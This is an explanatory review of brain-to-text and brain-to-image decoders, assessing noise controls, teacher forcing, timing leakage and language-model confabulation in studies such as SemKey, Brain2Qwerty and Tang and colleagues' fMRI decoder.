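*EEG-to-Text Translation* (2025) appears to have tested its system, R1 Translator, with teacher forcing. It reports a word error rate of 72.8 percent, close to the 75 percent that Jo and colleagues measured with teacher forcing and far from the 100 percent they measured without it. The sample output also looks teacher-forced. For a review that opens with "Fans of the TV series", the output begins "of the film series", as if the model had received the first word and only had to continue.

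*Decoding Thoughts Refining Words*, a student project that replicated R1 Translator, tested it without teacher forcing and got a BLEU-1 of about 12 percent. Tuning the system and changing how it selected and tidied its words raised this to about 19 percent. An improvement of that size could happen without any better reading of the EEG, so BLEU scores need to be compared with scores on noise even without teacher forcing.

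By 2026, authors were more open about the problem. Wang and colleagues reprinted scores of 40 to 45 percent from three earlier systems, but labelled them as teacher-forced and tested their own system without teacher forcing. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, also from 2026, acknowledges that EEG-to-text models generally depend on teacher forcing in evaluation. It attributes this partly to unstable EEG in existing datasets, and presents experiments with new recordings as evidence that decoding can work without the true text.

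*Guiding LLMs to Decode Text via Aligning Semantics in EEG Signals* avoids teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct preceding words, by having a language model propose words and using the EEG to rank them. Its BLEU-1 is only 21.3 percent, according to *Brain-CLIPLM*, but that may be better evidence of decoding than a score in the forties with teacher forcing.

### What newer decoders wrote from noise

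Wang and colleagues ran noise tests on their own system, SemKey, and on Wang and Ji's model and GLIM, all without teacher forcing. They also measured content recall, the percentage of the true sentence's nouns, verbs and adjectives that appeared in the output. In an identification test, they checked whether each output was closer in meaning to the true sentence than to 23 others.

| System | Right sentence out of 24, from EEG (chance 4.2%) | Content recall, EEG | Content recall, noise | Text written from noise |
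|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's model | 4.2% | 2.04% | 2.04% | The same sentence as from EEG |
| GLIM | 10.7% | 1.24% | 0.56% | Mostly grammatical sentences, many with nonsensical names |
| SemKey | 16.2% | 2.71% | 0.04% | Gibberish |

Wang and Ji's model produced the same sentence every time, yet it scored higher than GLIM on content recall because the sentence's common words happened to match some of the true ones. In the identification test, the model scored exactly at chance.

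GLIM wrote lines such as "He was the wife of Lord Schoene-Seey St. Bush" when given pure noise. But it did better than chance on real EEG, and its sentence openings varied more when it received noise, so it was not ignoring its input.

SemKey estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, whether its tone is neutral, its length and how predictable its words are. It puts these estimates into the language model's prompt and feeds the EEG features into the step that produces each new word. When given noise, SemKey produces gibberish. Wang and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, since a reader would at least know that something had gone wrong.

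That warning disappears when the signal is poor but not absent. The researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the EEG features for a sentence about the writer Aldous Huxley. At 75 percent noise, SemKey produced "Jeremy Schwartzman is an American actor". Even with no added noise, its output described Nicola Carvinsky, an American politician, actress, producer and writer. A loose electrode or a tired user is more likely to produce a partly degraded signal than pure noise, so a decoder that fails safely on pure noise may still mislead people in practice.

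The identification result also needs a stricter baseline. The sentences came from film reviews or from Wikipedia text that was mostly biographical. A decoder that could detect only the type of text, and guessed among sentences of that type, would pick the right one about 8 percent of the time. SemKey's 16 percent is still better, but about half of it could come from topic alone. Like GLIM, SemKey receives labels for the person and the dataset, which may reveal part of the topic.

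The noise test doesn't show how much those labels helped. Wang and colleagues' notation suggests that they substituted noise for the output of the network that processes the EEG, not for the recording itself. This substitution would also have removed anything the network had taken from the labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SemKey is far from practical use.

### What each control can rule out

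These tests leave different explanations open. The table shows which ones remain when a decoder does clearly better with the correct recordings than in the control condition, or clearly better than chance in the identification test.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of the recording | The output would have been equally good with any input | The decoder recognises the person or task, or uses eye movements |
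| Recordings paired with the wrong sentences | The benefit came from general features of the recordings or the style of the texts | The decoder uses eye or muscle signals that belong to the right sentence |
| The language model alone | Ordinary English was enough to predict the words | The brain input has only taught the system the style of the test texts |
| Test sentences absent from training | The decoder memorised the answers | The decoder ignores the recording and writes typical sentences |
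| Identification among fixed candidates | One generic sentence would have done equally well | The true text leaked in, or the wrong candidates were easy to eliminate |

No single check in the table is enough. Wang and Ji had kept the test sentences out of training, and their model still ignored the EEG. An identification test alone would not have exposed the problem either. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's output with teacher forcing matched the right sentence out of 24 in 68.5 percent of cases, because the true text was shaping the output.

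Researchers guard against data leakage by keeping test sentences out of the training set, but this is difficult because in many datasets several people read or hear the same sentence. If researchers split the brain recordings at random, one person's recording for a sentence may go into the training set and another person's into the test set. The decoder can then learn the sentence from the first recording and repeat it for the second.

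Most of these controls predate Wang and Ji's paper. *Brain-to-text* (2015), a study with implanted electrodes, randomised the part of the decoder that recognised speech sounds, to see what the dictionary and language model could produce alone. It also trained a version of the decoder on recordings shifted by half their length relative to the words. The shifted recordings still looked like brain activity, so they were a harder test than random numbers.

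None of the five controls can separate brain activity from eye movements, because both were recorded while the person read the same sentence, so researchers also need to test the eye data alone. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) did something close to this for models that classify text. It added EEG, eye tracking or random noise to the text and compared the results. EEG always did at least as well as eye tracking. For one task, the full EEG signal was mostly less useful than random noise, but some of its frequency bands were clearly more useful.

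### The controls at work in an MEG study

Jayalath and colleagues built a decoder for heard speech and tested it more carefully than most. Their main dataset was 50 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. For each word, the decoder chose from the 250 most common words in the stories, which made up 68 percent of the text. A language model then rescored the sequences and guessed the words not on the list.

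Researchers tested the finished decoder on noise with the same average and spread as the MEG recordings, and reported the scores at each stage of processing. This shows what the language model contributed.

| Processing | BLEU-1, noise | BLEU-1, MEG | Word error rate, noise | Word error rate, MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each position | 0.07 | 0.19 | 100% | 90% |
| With language model rescoring | 0.10 | 0.22 | 99% | 90% |
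| With rescoring and guessed words | 0.15 | 0.25 | 98% | 91% |

The real MEG recordings scored better than noise at every stage, so the decoder was using the MEG. But the language model more than doubled the BLEU-1 score for noise, and the gap between MEG and noise narrowed from 0.12 to 0.10. The word error rate for MEG did not improve. At the first stage, BERTScore was 0.74 for both noise and MEG, although BLEU-1 and the word error rate both differed.

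In their comparison with earlier systems, Jayalath and colleagues report that their full system scored 0.18 above chance on BLEU-1, where chance means randomly chosen words. It scored about 0.10 above noise passed through the same language model. They list Tang and colleagues' fMRI decoder at 0.05 above chance, but Tang and colleagues used a stricter baseline, text that a language model wrote without the scan. The gap between the two systems is therefore smaller than the difference between 0.18 and 0.05.

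The researchers took thorough precautions against leakage. The test chapters came from separate recording sessions. When they added a second dataset to the training, they removed two Sherlock Holmes sessions because the same stories appeared in that dataset's validation and test material.

They also checked for a less obvious problem, which they call nonsense correlations. Recordings drift slowly over a session, and the topic of a story changes slowly too. A decoder could learn which level of drift goes with which part of the story, then use this to guess neighbouring sentences. They compared splitting the data randomly within sessions with splitting it between sessions. Word accuracy was 28.2 percent either way, so drift didn't seem to be helping the decoder.

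The decoder still received the start time of each word, and small random errors in these times sharply reduced its accuracy. Without any timing information, BLEU-1 was 0.07 to 0.08, about the same as for random words. The character error rate was 73 percent, compared with 87 percent for chance, so the decoder still recovered some information about the words. Researchers can get exact word timings from an audiobook that a person listens to, but not from silent thought.

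### Does a library of possible answers weaken Brain-CLIPLM's claim?

The keyword system in *Brain-CLIPLM* uses EEG from reading and a list of 100 words. In its main test, the researchers gave Llama-2 five keywords and the five most similar sentences from a library. They then ranked the library's sentences by similarity in meaning to the output. The correct sentence ranked in the top five 67.6 percent of the time.

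They compared this with two controls. Random keywords gave 12.3 percent, and keywords taken from the true sentence gave 91.2 percent. The language model and library were the same in each case, so the keywords from the recordings must have contributed a good deal.

The library weakens the claim that the system reconstructs sentences, because it held all of the between 300 and 407 sentences in the reading task, including the test sentences. If the right sentence was among the five that the language model received, the model could copy it. Someone composing a new message would have no such library.

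Results without the library are more informative about the recordings. When the language model wrote a sentence from the keywords alone, the right answer was among the top five 38.2 percent of the time. Prompting the model to plan the sentence first raised this to 52.3 percent. Both results are well above chance, which is between 1.2 and 1.7 percent, but the paper reports the random-keyword control only for the full system.

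The random keywords in that control contain no information about the sentence, so they should also have succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, but they succeeded 12.3 percent of the time. This suggests that the system was getting information about the right answer from somewhere else, or that the test sentences were ones it was already likely to choose. The paper also reports 67.6 percent accuracy for keyword recovery, but that is a different task, so it is hard to tell how well the EEG stage works by itself.

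Finally, the system used eye tracking to divide the EEG into words, as Wang and Ji's did. The researchers removed the signals caused by eye movements from the EEG but treated the word boundaries as part of the measurement. Using those boundaries is fair in a reading experiment, but eye tracking would provide none for a person thinking with their eyes closed.

### The same problem with pictures

Decoders that reconstruct what a person saw can also add details that the scan lacks. They use an image generator instead of a language model, and the generator can turn a vague signal into a photograph-like image. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined recent fMRI decoders of this kind, which had produced impressive images on a large public dataset. The test pictures in that dataset were new but often resembled the training pictures.

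The researchers tried the same methods on another dataset, whose test pictures came from categories absent from training, and performance dropped. They also used a mathematical analysis and simulations to show that a decoder trained on pictures from a few clusters may be able to produce only outputs that resemble those clusters. They concluded that the realistic images may result largely from sorting the scan into a familiar category, combined with hallucination by the image generator.

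Keeping the exact test sentences out of a text decoder's training data is a weak safeguard if the test sentences closely resemble the training sentences. A picture decoder trained on many beaches might correctly recognise from a scan that someone was looking at a beach, and the generator would then add waves, a sky and perhaps some people, none of which came from the scan.

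## How much do the best decoders recover from the brain?

A decoder can pass a noise test and still recover very little. How much it recovers depends heavily on what the person was doing. Error rates are lowest for people who were typing, or trying to type or speak, and highest for people who listened to a story in a scanner.

The scores also measure different things. Yang and colleagues distinguish between picking the right answer from a list of candidates, recovering the meaning of a passage, and transcribing its exact words. All three can produce text, but a decoder may do well at one and badly at another. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret each score under the conditions of its own study and do not pool them.

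### Heard stories

In their fMRI study, Tang and colleagues trained a decoder for each of three people on about 16 hours of that person's scans. Each fMRI image mixes the effects of several seconds of speech, so an exact transcript was not a realistic aim. The decoders' word error rates on heard speech were 92 to 94 percent, which means that correcting the text would take nearly as many changes as there were words in the story. That is close to complete failure at reproducing the wording, but even a good paraphrase would score almost as badly as nonsense on this measure.

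The evidence for this decoder is that its text resembles the true story in meaning. In Antonello and colleagues' test, it outscored text written without the scan by 16 standard deviations, which is far too much to be chance. But we can infer little from that figure about how close the text came to the story, because a small advantage that persists through a long recording can also be many standard deviations above chance.

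Jalouzot and colleagues measured how much information fMRI scans contain about the story a person is hearing, without generating any text. They trained a network to predict, from the scan, the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent the words the person was hearing. They then ranked about 2,000 passages by how well each matched the prediction. For three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, the top ten included the right passage 27 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent for ten passages picked at random. For the other five people, who had about four hours of data each, the rate was 6 percent.

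The decoder generated no text, so a language model could not have invented this result. But the task is easier than it sounds. Each passage covered about eight seconds of speech and a new one began every two seconds, so neighbouring passages shared many words. All 2,000 came from little more than an hour of stories, and a decoder that found roughly the right 20 seconds would often have the right passage in its top ten.

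Jalouzot and colleagues found that their decoder captured grammar better than meaning, at least on the measures they chose, though people often describe fMRI decoders as recovering the gist of what someone heard.

### Heard words, and how their timing leaked

EEG and MEG are fast enough to follow individual words. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* tested a decoder on 723 people who read or listened to Dutch, English or French. For each word, the decoder converted three seconds of the recording, starting when the word began, into a list of numbers representing a meaning. It then ranked 250 candidate words by how well they matched. The right word was in the top ten up to 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent by chance. Processing all the words of a sentence together, instead of one at a time, improved accuracy by half on average.

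*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) shows that a decoder can get nearly all of that improvement from word timing, without any brain data. People say several words in three seconds, so the three-second windows for neighbouring words overlap. A bump in the overlapping part of the recording appears in both windows, shifted by the time between the starts of the two words. A network given both windows can measure this shift and so estimate how long the first word took to say. This narrows the options considerably, since few long words take as little time as "the".

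Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on the 50 most common words in a dataset of one person listening to around 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. They trained the decoder on the real MEG, and separately on an artificial signal of random pulses cut into windows at the same moments. The table shows how often the top-ranked word was correct, with all 50 words weighted equally, so guessing would score 2 percent.

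| What the decoder received | Correct word out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| One continuous artificial signal, whole sentence together | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| A separate artificial signal for each word | 5.8% |
| Real MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |

The artificial signal did about as well as the brain recording. This was also true in two other datasets of people listening to stories, and when the researchers applied the trained decoders to 32 other people.

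An ordinary noise test, which draws fresh noise for every word, could easily have missed the problem. The researchers would have compared 22.3 percent with 5.8 percent and concluded that the decoder relied on the brain. But fresh noise removes the overlap between windows as well as the brain activity, so the test can't show which of the two the decoder was using. The audiobook decoder that Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones compared with noise in 2025 builds on the same method, so part of its lead over noise may also have come from timing. That would fit the fact that its accuracy fell sharply when the word timings were slightly wrong.

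In two of the nine datasets in the 2025 word-decoding study, people read words that each stayed on the screen for the same time, so the timing could not help identify them. These were also the only two datasets in which processing the whole sentence together did not help, which suggests that timing may explain the benefit in the others. Stéphane d'Ascoli, the study's first author, checked a draft of the critique.

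Some of the study's other findings now look less secure. In one dataset, top-ten accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent when the decoder averaged its predictions over eight occurrences of the same word. Averaging reduces noise in the brain signal, but it also gives a better estimate of how long the word usually lasts. The decoder's wrong guesses also tended to have the same number of letters as the right word. When people were listening, this too could be because the decoder was picking up on word duration.

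The 9.5 percent for single words is the more reliable figure. It is nearly five times chance, so MEG carries information about which word a person heard, but the decoder's first choice was still wrong about nine times out of ten. *MEG2text* (2026), which used the same collection of recordings, suggests that rankings may understate what a decoder has learned. In a decoder retrained for that study, some words had informative scores but never entered the top ten.

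### Two weak sources that work together

Jayalath and Parker Jones later built a decoder that reads each word separately, and combined it with the language model Qwen3-8B. Their main test used 100 short requests that a patient might make to hospital staff, with a vocabulary of 92 words. The researchers assembled these sentences from brain recordings of single words, so nobody heard the sentences themselves. They used five separate recordings for each word, all from sessions kept out of training.

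| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Brain data from the wrong words and language model | 88.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

The brain recordings and the language model each got about a quarter of the words right alone, and nearly two-thirds together. The combination did so much better because they made different mistakes. The recordings helped with verbs, while the language model mostly supplied function words. When noise replaced the recordings, the system did worse than the language model alone, because the random scores pushed it away from the language model's best guesses. These results are strong evidence that the brain data contributed to the combined result, but few papers publish all the figures needed to show this.

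The score depends on favourable conditions. With one recording of each word instead of five, the error rate was 65.6 percent, only about eight points lower than the language model's rate without brain data. The decoder also received the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence. Qwen's prompt described a patient making a short request to hospital staff, and replacing it with a generic prompt raised the error rate from 36.6 to 55.2 percent. A prompt describing some other situation would presumably bias the output from the same recordings towards different sentences.

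### Typed sentences

Typing is easier to decode because each letter goes with a movement. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty, a system developed at Meta with research partners in France and Spain. The participants were 35 skilled typists, all native Spanish speakers. Each read a sentence of five to eight words on a screen, one word at a time, waited a second and a half, and then typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. Twenty did this during EEG and twenty during MEG, including five who did both, and each session lasted a little under an hour.

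The 2025 preprint reports a character error rate of 32 percent with MEG and 67 percent with EEG. The MEG rate ranged from 19 percent for the best participant to 45 percent for the worst. In the version that *Nature Neuroscience* published in June 2026, the overall rates are 29 percent with MEG and 65 percent with EEG, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Brain2Qwerty also processes overlapping windows together, one for each keystroke, so Jayalath and Parker Jones tested whether it relied on the timing shortcut. It identified 34.9 percent of characters from real MEG and 6.8 percent from an artificial signal. The measure weights every key equally, and chance is 3.45 percent. Keystroke timing therefore explains very little of Brain2Qwerty's success.

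Brain2Qwerty seems to decode mostly finger movement. Lévy and colleagues found that it tended to confuse keys that are close together. When they sorted the network's internal representations of the keys into two groups, the groups matched the left and right hands exactly. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) describes the newer version as decoding sentences "from thoughts", but these experiments don't show what the decoder would do if someone only thought of a sentence without moving their fingers.

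#### What the language model adds

Brain2Qwerty works in three stages. The first network estimates each letter from half a second of recording. A second network revises the estimates using the rest of the sentence, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia corrects the result by predicting each character from the ones before it. With MEG, the error rate was roughly 53 percent after the first stage and 39 percent after the second, calculated from the separate rates Lévy and colleagues give for correctly and wrongly typed letters. The language model reduced the error rate to 32 percent. The second stage probably learned some Spanish too, since it was trained on whole sentences.

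From one person's recording of "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"), the first network produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii", and the second improved this to "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo". The language model then got every letter right. Enough letters came from the recording that few other sentences would have fit.

Another typist, given the same sentence, pressed "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". The right hand seems to have been one key too far to the left. Brain2Qwerty again produced the correct sentence, and Lévy and colleagues scored it as correct because they compared the output with the sentence people had read, not with the keys they pressed. This makes sense for a communication device, whose users want to convey their meaning, but it means that an output scored as correct can differ from what the person typed.

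EEG gave the same language model much less information. For "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos", the system produced "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos". The words are all real Spanish, but "celos" means jealousy, and the original sentence was about "types" and "challenges".

The researchers tuned the weight on the language model's score to 5, where Bayes' rule would set it to 1. A high weight may partly compensate for a network that is too confident in its letters. It would also favour common words over rare ones, which were already the hardest to decode. Before the language model's correction, the character error rate was 17 percent for determiners such as "la" and "los", and 68 percent for words absent from the training sentences. An unfamiliar name would therefore be much more likely to come out wrong than the small words around it.

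#### The newer version

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain2Qwerty v2. The researchers recorded nine people for ten hours each as the participants typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The system no longer needs to know when each key was pressed. Its average word error rate is 39 percent. For the best participant, half of the sentences had no more than one wrong word, and the news site The Decoder gives that person's error rate as 22 percent.

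*Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, breaks down the v2 result. The network that reads the MEG has a word error rate of 55 percent by itself. Adding an n-gram model lowers this to 43 percent, and a fine-tuned large language model lowers it to 39 percent. So the network gets nearly half of the words right from the recordings alone.

According to *Myovox*, the large language model can raise the character error rate while lowering the word error rate, because it writes a new sentence instead of choosing among the network's letters. It may replace a misspelled word with a correctly spelled one that shares fewer letters with the true word. The reader then loses the misspelling as a sign that the decoder was unsure.

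Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the company's 61 percent word accuracy with 8 percent for other non-invasive methods. That 8 percent is equivalent to a word error rate of 92 percent, the best that Tang and colleagues achieved. If the 8 percent comes from their study, Meta was comparing people who were typing with people who were listening to stories, and the gap would reflect the difference between the tasks as well as progress in decoding.

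Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling of the data should raise accuracy by about the same amount. It is still unknown whether this continues beyond ten hours of data per person.

### Implants for people who cannot move or speak

Implants achieve much lower error rates, even though their users are paralysed. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (*Nature Neuroscience*, March 2026) reports one of the best results. Two people with tetraplegia, one from ALS and one from a spinal cord injury, attempted to type with both hands. Electrodes in the cortex picked up the attempted finger movements, and a 5-gram language model improved the sentences. Typing speed reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6 percent, and calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

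A language model still makes a difference at this level. Lévy and colleagues cite an earlier implant by Willett's group whose character error rate was below 6 percent, and fell below 1 percent when a correction model revised the text afterwards. The vocabulary and language models made a similarly large difference to the spelling device of Metzger and colleagues. In both cases, the models had many correct letters, which limited the sentences they could produce.

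Decoding attempted speech is harder in some ways, because speech is fast and its sounds run together. In 2021 a system by Moses and colleagues had a median word error rate of 25.6 percent with a 50-word vocabulary, as Jayalath and Parker Jones note. By 2023 Metzger's group had reached 79 words a minute with a character error rate of 15.2 percent, on a set of sentences containing 372 different words, according to Lévy and colleagues. Zhang (2025) has since reported a new record on a speech-decoding benchmark, using a network pretrained on recordings from several tasks and more than one species.

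Zhang's main system uses a single network to turn neural activity into sentences, without first producing phonemes for a separate language model to assemble. Training all the stages together may reduce errors, but, as with Ye and colleagues' fMRI system, researchers can no longer see directly what the brain recording alone contributed.

Heard language is also easier to decode from inside the brain. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 Mandarin speakers through depth electrodes, thin probes that reach well below the brain's surface. In the best case, the character error rate was 14.71 percent for sentences people spoke and 21.80 percent for sentences they heard. So the high error rates for heard stories in fMRI and MEG are probably partly due to the sensors.

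### Inner speech

Kunz and colleagues studied inner speech partly because attempting to speak is tiring for people with paralysis. Kunz told the *New York Times* that if users only had to imagine speaking, "they could use the system for longer". In the real-time test, the participant imagined saying a sentence shown at the top of a screen while the decoder's version appeared underneath, as a photograph in Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* shows.

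The decoder made many errors, but the result shows that implants can pick up whole sentences that a person says silently, without trying to move. According to a summary from NINDS, the US institute that funds research on neurological disorders, the team could also decode individual words from all four participants during both inner and attempted speech.

These were favourable conditions for decoding inner speech. The participants had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech movements, and they were deliberately saying a sentence in their heads. The researchers knew which sentence it was supposed to be. Decoding recovered much less in the study's tests of less deliberate inner speech, such as counting.

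### Spontaneous thoughts and memories of a crime

No study has shown that a decoder can accurately transcribe a person's spontaneous thoughts, or has recovered an accurate account of a crime from the brain activity of someone who committed or witnessed it. Jayalath and Parker Jones say that their own method has yet to decode even deliberately imagined speech. They used heard speech because the brain responds to it more strongly and researchers know when each word occurs.

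Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* reports on "mind captioning", which uses fMRI to write descriptions of what a person is seeing or picturing. These results come closest to decoding private thought, since a description of an imagined scene is more private than a transcript of an audiobook. But such a description does not show that the scene happened, or that a decoder could find a particular memory in someone who wasn't trying to recall it.

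A transcript might also be the wrong form for many thoughts. Zimmer (2025), reporting on the inner-speech study for the *New York Times*, notes that scientists disagree about what inner speech is, and that some think much of our thinking involves no language. A decoder that always outputs sentences would put even a wordless thought into words, and those words would come from the language model.

All the people in the table below cooperated with the researchers, usually for many hours.

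| Target | Recording | Vocabulary | Error | What the language model contributed | How the person cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard stories (Tang and colleagues) | fMRI, 3 people | Unrestricted | 92–94% of words | Wrote all the candidate text | Listened in a scanner for about 16 hours |
| Single heard words (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | MEG, 1 person | 50 words | 90.5% of words | None | Listened for around 80 hours |
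| Requests assembled from heard words (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | MEG, 1 person, 5 recordings per word | 92 words | 36.6% of words | Reduced the error from 74.3% | Same listener and recordings |
| Typed sentences (Brain2Qwerty) | MEG or EEG, 35 people | Unrestricted | 29% of characters with MEG, 65% with EEG | About 7 points with MEG, in the preprint | Memorised and typed sentences for about an hour |
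| Typed sentences (Brain2Qwerty v2) | MEG, 9 people | Unrestricted | 39% of words | Reduced the error from 55% | Typed for 10 hours |
| Attempted spelling (Metzger and colleagues) | Surface electrodes, 1 person | 1,152 words | 10.53% of words | With the vocabulary, reduced character error from 35.1% to 6.13% | Silently attempted a code word for each letter |
| Attempted typing (2026 implant) | Electrodes within the cortex, 2 people | Full keyboard | 1.6% of words | A 5-gram model improved the sentences | Attempted to move their fingers |
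| Cued inner speech (Kunz and colleagues) | Electrodes within the cortex, 3 people in the real-time test | Up to 125,000 words | Many errors | Assembled phonemes into words | Imagined saying a sentence shown on a screen |

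## What does a confabulated thought look like, and why is it believed?

Tang and colleagues published the full output of their fMRI decoder for three participants who listened to the same ten-minute story. In "Where There's Smoke", from The Moth Radio Hour, Jenifer Hixson describes jumping out of her boyfriend's car during a fight. She meets another woman, who is crying and barefoot, and they share a cigarette. The decoder produced a different narrative for each participant, each fluent and mostly in the first person. The table paraphrases four moments.

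| Time | What Hixson said | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | She was crying and had no shoes or wallet, but she had her cigarettes | A woman was stressed and anxious | The narrator has a girlfriend and doesn't mind | The narrator was crying in a car, with no purse and no money for gas |
| 300 seconds | She had no driver's license and had just jumped out of a car. The other woman offered her a ride | The narrator had to get a license because her mother wanted her out of the house | The narrator might not manage the walk home, so called a friend for a ride | A woman had not started learning to drive, and the narrator pushed her out of the car |
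| 350–370 seconds | Behind every door of an apartment building, someone was crying, drunk, lonely or cruel | A woman's boyfriend beat her, and the narrator went to the police | The walls were covered in photos of children suffering abuse | The people in an apartment building were all crazy |
| 420 seconds | The woman took a carton of cigarettes from under a bed | Someone grabbed a shotgun and started loading it | The narrator grabbed a box of Christmas cards | A friend brought a metal box and tools to open it |

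Parts of the transcripts match the story too closely to dismiss. At 10 seconds, the third transcript includes the tears and the missing money, and at 300 seconds driving or a ride appears in all three. At 350 seconds, all three become grim as Hixson describes the misery in the building.

But the boyfriend who "beat her up" and the line "so i went to the cops" are inventions. Hixson had said earlier that her own boyfriend had a very bad temper and would drive after her, yelling. She did not say that he hit her, and nobody in the story goes to the police. The listener may have been thinking about domestic violence, and the decoder might have picked up that real thought even though it wasn't in the story. A simpler explanation is that the language model had just generated text about a woman being beaten, and a violent boyfriend was a likely continuation. We can't tell from the transcript which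 explanation is right.

The language model also supplied much of the style. Tang and colleagues had trained it further on Reddit comments and autobiographical stories, so it tended to write confessions and anecdotes. At the point where Hixson realised she had nothing to light her cigarette with, the second participant's transcript included "i know this will get buried". Reddit users often write this when they expect few people to see their comment.

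### How a reader would go wrong

Suppose an investigator had the third participant's transcript but not the story, and learned from other evidence that there really had been a car, a woman who couldn't drive and a ride home. Those details are all close to the story, and they would make the line "i had to push her out of the car", from the same passage, more believable. In the story, the narrator jumped out by herself. The decoder found roughly the right event but changed who did what, so the transcript describes an assault instead of an escape.

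This kind of error is hard to notice because people normally judge an account as a whole. If a witness gets several details right, we have some reason to trust the next one. But in a decoded transcript, the brain evidence may support one phrase and the language model may have added the next. Tang and colleagues highlighted the passages that matched the story better than chance, but they needed the original words to identify them.

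The shotgun appears in only one of the three listeners' transcripts, which is another reason to doubt it. An investigator decoding a suspect's private thoughts would have only one brain to scan, and rerunning the decoder on the same scan could repeat the error.

The transcripts of imagined stories are more worrying because the participants were silently telling a story instead of hearing one. In one story, a man keeps checking his phone in the hope that his wife has called to say she is moving back, but she never does. For the third participant, the decoder's transcript began with someone hoping that a woman would say she missed them, which is close, but continued with "no she was dead when i found her this is the truth". For the second participant, the transcript of the same moment described police officers who wanted to talk about what had happened. Another imagined story was about a small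 boy who wouldn't eat his dinner, and one of its transcripts opened with concern about how long someone would spend in jail.

Rainer Goebel, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, told the Science Media Centre that the results for imagined speech and silent films were statistically significant but too poor to trust. He also suggested that the language model could "mask" the weakness of fMRI. He thought it most important that a device for patients who can't speak should not generate false statements. That seems at least as important when the device is used on a suspect, who has less chance to correct them.

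### The best example reaches the news

Few readers see the whole transcript. The University of Texas at Austin, where Tang and colleagues worked, announced the study with a handful of examples. In one, a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The example comes from the third participant's transcript at 300 seconds, and it leaves out the decoder's next words, in which the narrator pushes the woman out of the car.

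Someone who sees only the good examples will overestimate how often the decoder gets things right and won't know what its errors look like. Showing a good example isn't dishonest, and Tang and colleagues published the rest for anyone to check.

Showing only the best of several generated pictures can make a decoder look convincing even when the brain data contains no information about what the person saw. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* examined a method that generated five pictures from each scan and displayed the one most similar to the picture the person had seen, which required knowing the right answer. The researchers then shuffled the brain data separately for each small cube of the brain, which removed any information about the pictures. They still got convincing results by generating five pictures and keeping the best. Another method they tested did not select pictures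 this way, and its developers later displayed three pictures chosen at random from five.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) calculate how much selection weakens the evidence in *Phantom Evidence*. Both also worked on the shuffling study, so this is not an independent assessment, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In their illustrative example, a system with no information about the target produces a convincing result 2 percent of the time, and a genuine system does so 90 percent of the time. One convincing result then has a likelihood ratio of 45 (0.90/0.02) in favour of the genuine system.

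Now suppose the researchers try 20 independent versions of the analysis and report the best. The chance of at least one convincing result without any information is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 0.33

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 divided by 0.33, or about 2.7. The displayed result looks the same, but it is now weak evidence. Readers can't make this correction unless the researchers say how many versions they tried.

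By the same reasoning, a realistic picture is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that genuine reconstructions look realistic 95 percent of the time and spurious ones 90 percent of the time, because the image generator makes nearly everything look realistic. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If the test is to identify the right picture among 100 difficult candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90 percent of the time and a spurious one 1 percent, for a ratio of 90. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, also treats realism as weak evidence.

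### The Weizmann Institute's "mind-reading" pictures

In September 2026, the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel publicised Brain-IT, a system that reconstructs pictures from fMRI scans of people looking at them. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI system that can ‘read your mind’ developed in Israel* that the Institute called it a "'mind-reading' AI model". Jeffay's article calls the accuracy remarkable, and Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, published in November, calls it eerie. Jeffay explains that the output is an AI-generated picture, not a photograph from the brain, and that the system has not reconstructed dreams or arbitrary thoughts, but the headline and the pictures probably make a stronger impression than these caveats.

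The article shows pictures from the Institute and lists a surfer, a clock tower and a giraffe among the images participants saw. The research paper, *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025), doesn't state how the researchers chose the examples in its figures from the 1,000 test pictures, and its main comparisons with other systems all use scans from one participant. But the paper doesn't describe generating several versions of a picture and keeping the best. It also includes many more examples in an appendix, some from three other participants, and a set of failures in which the system got either the content or the layout badly wrong.

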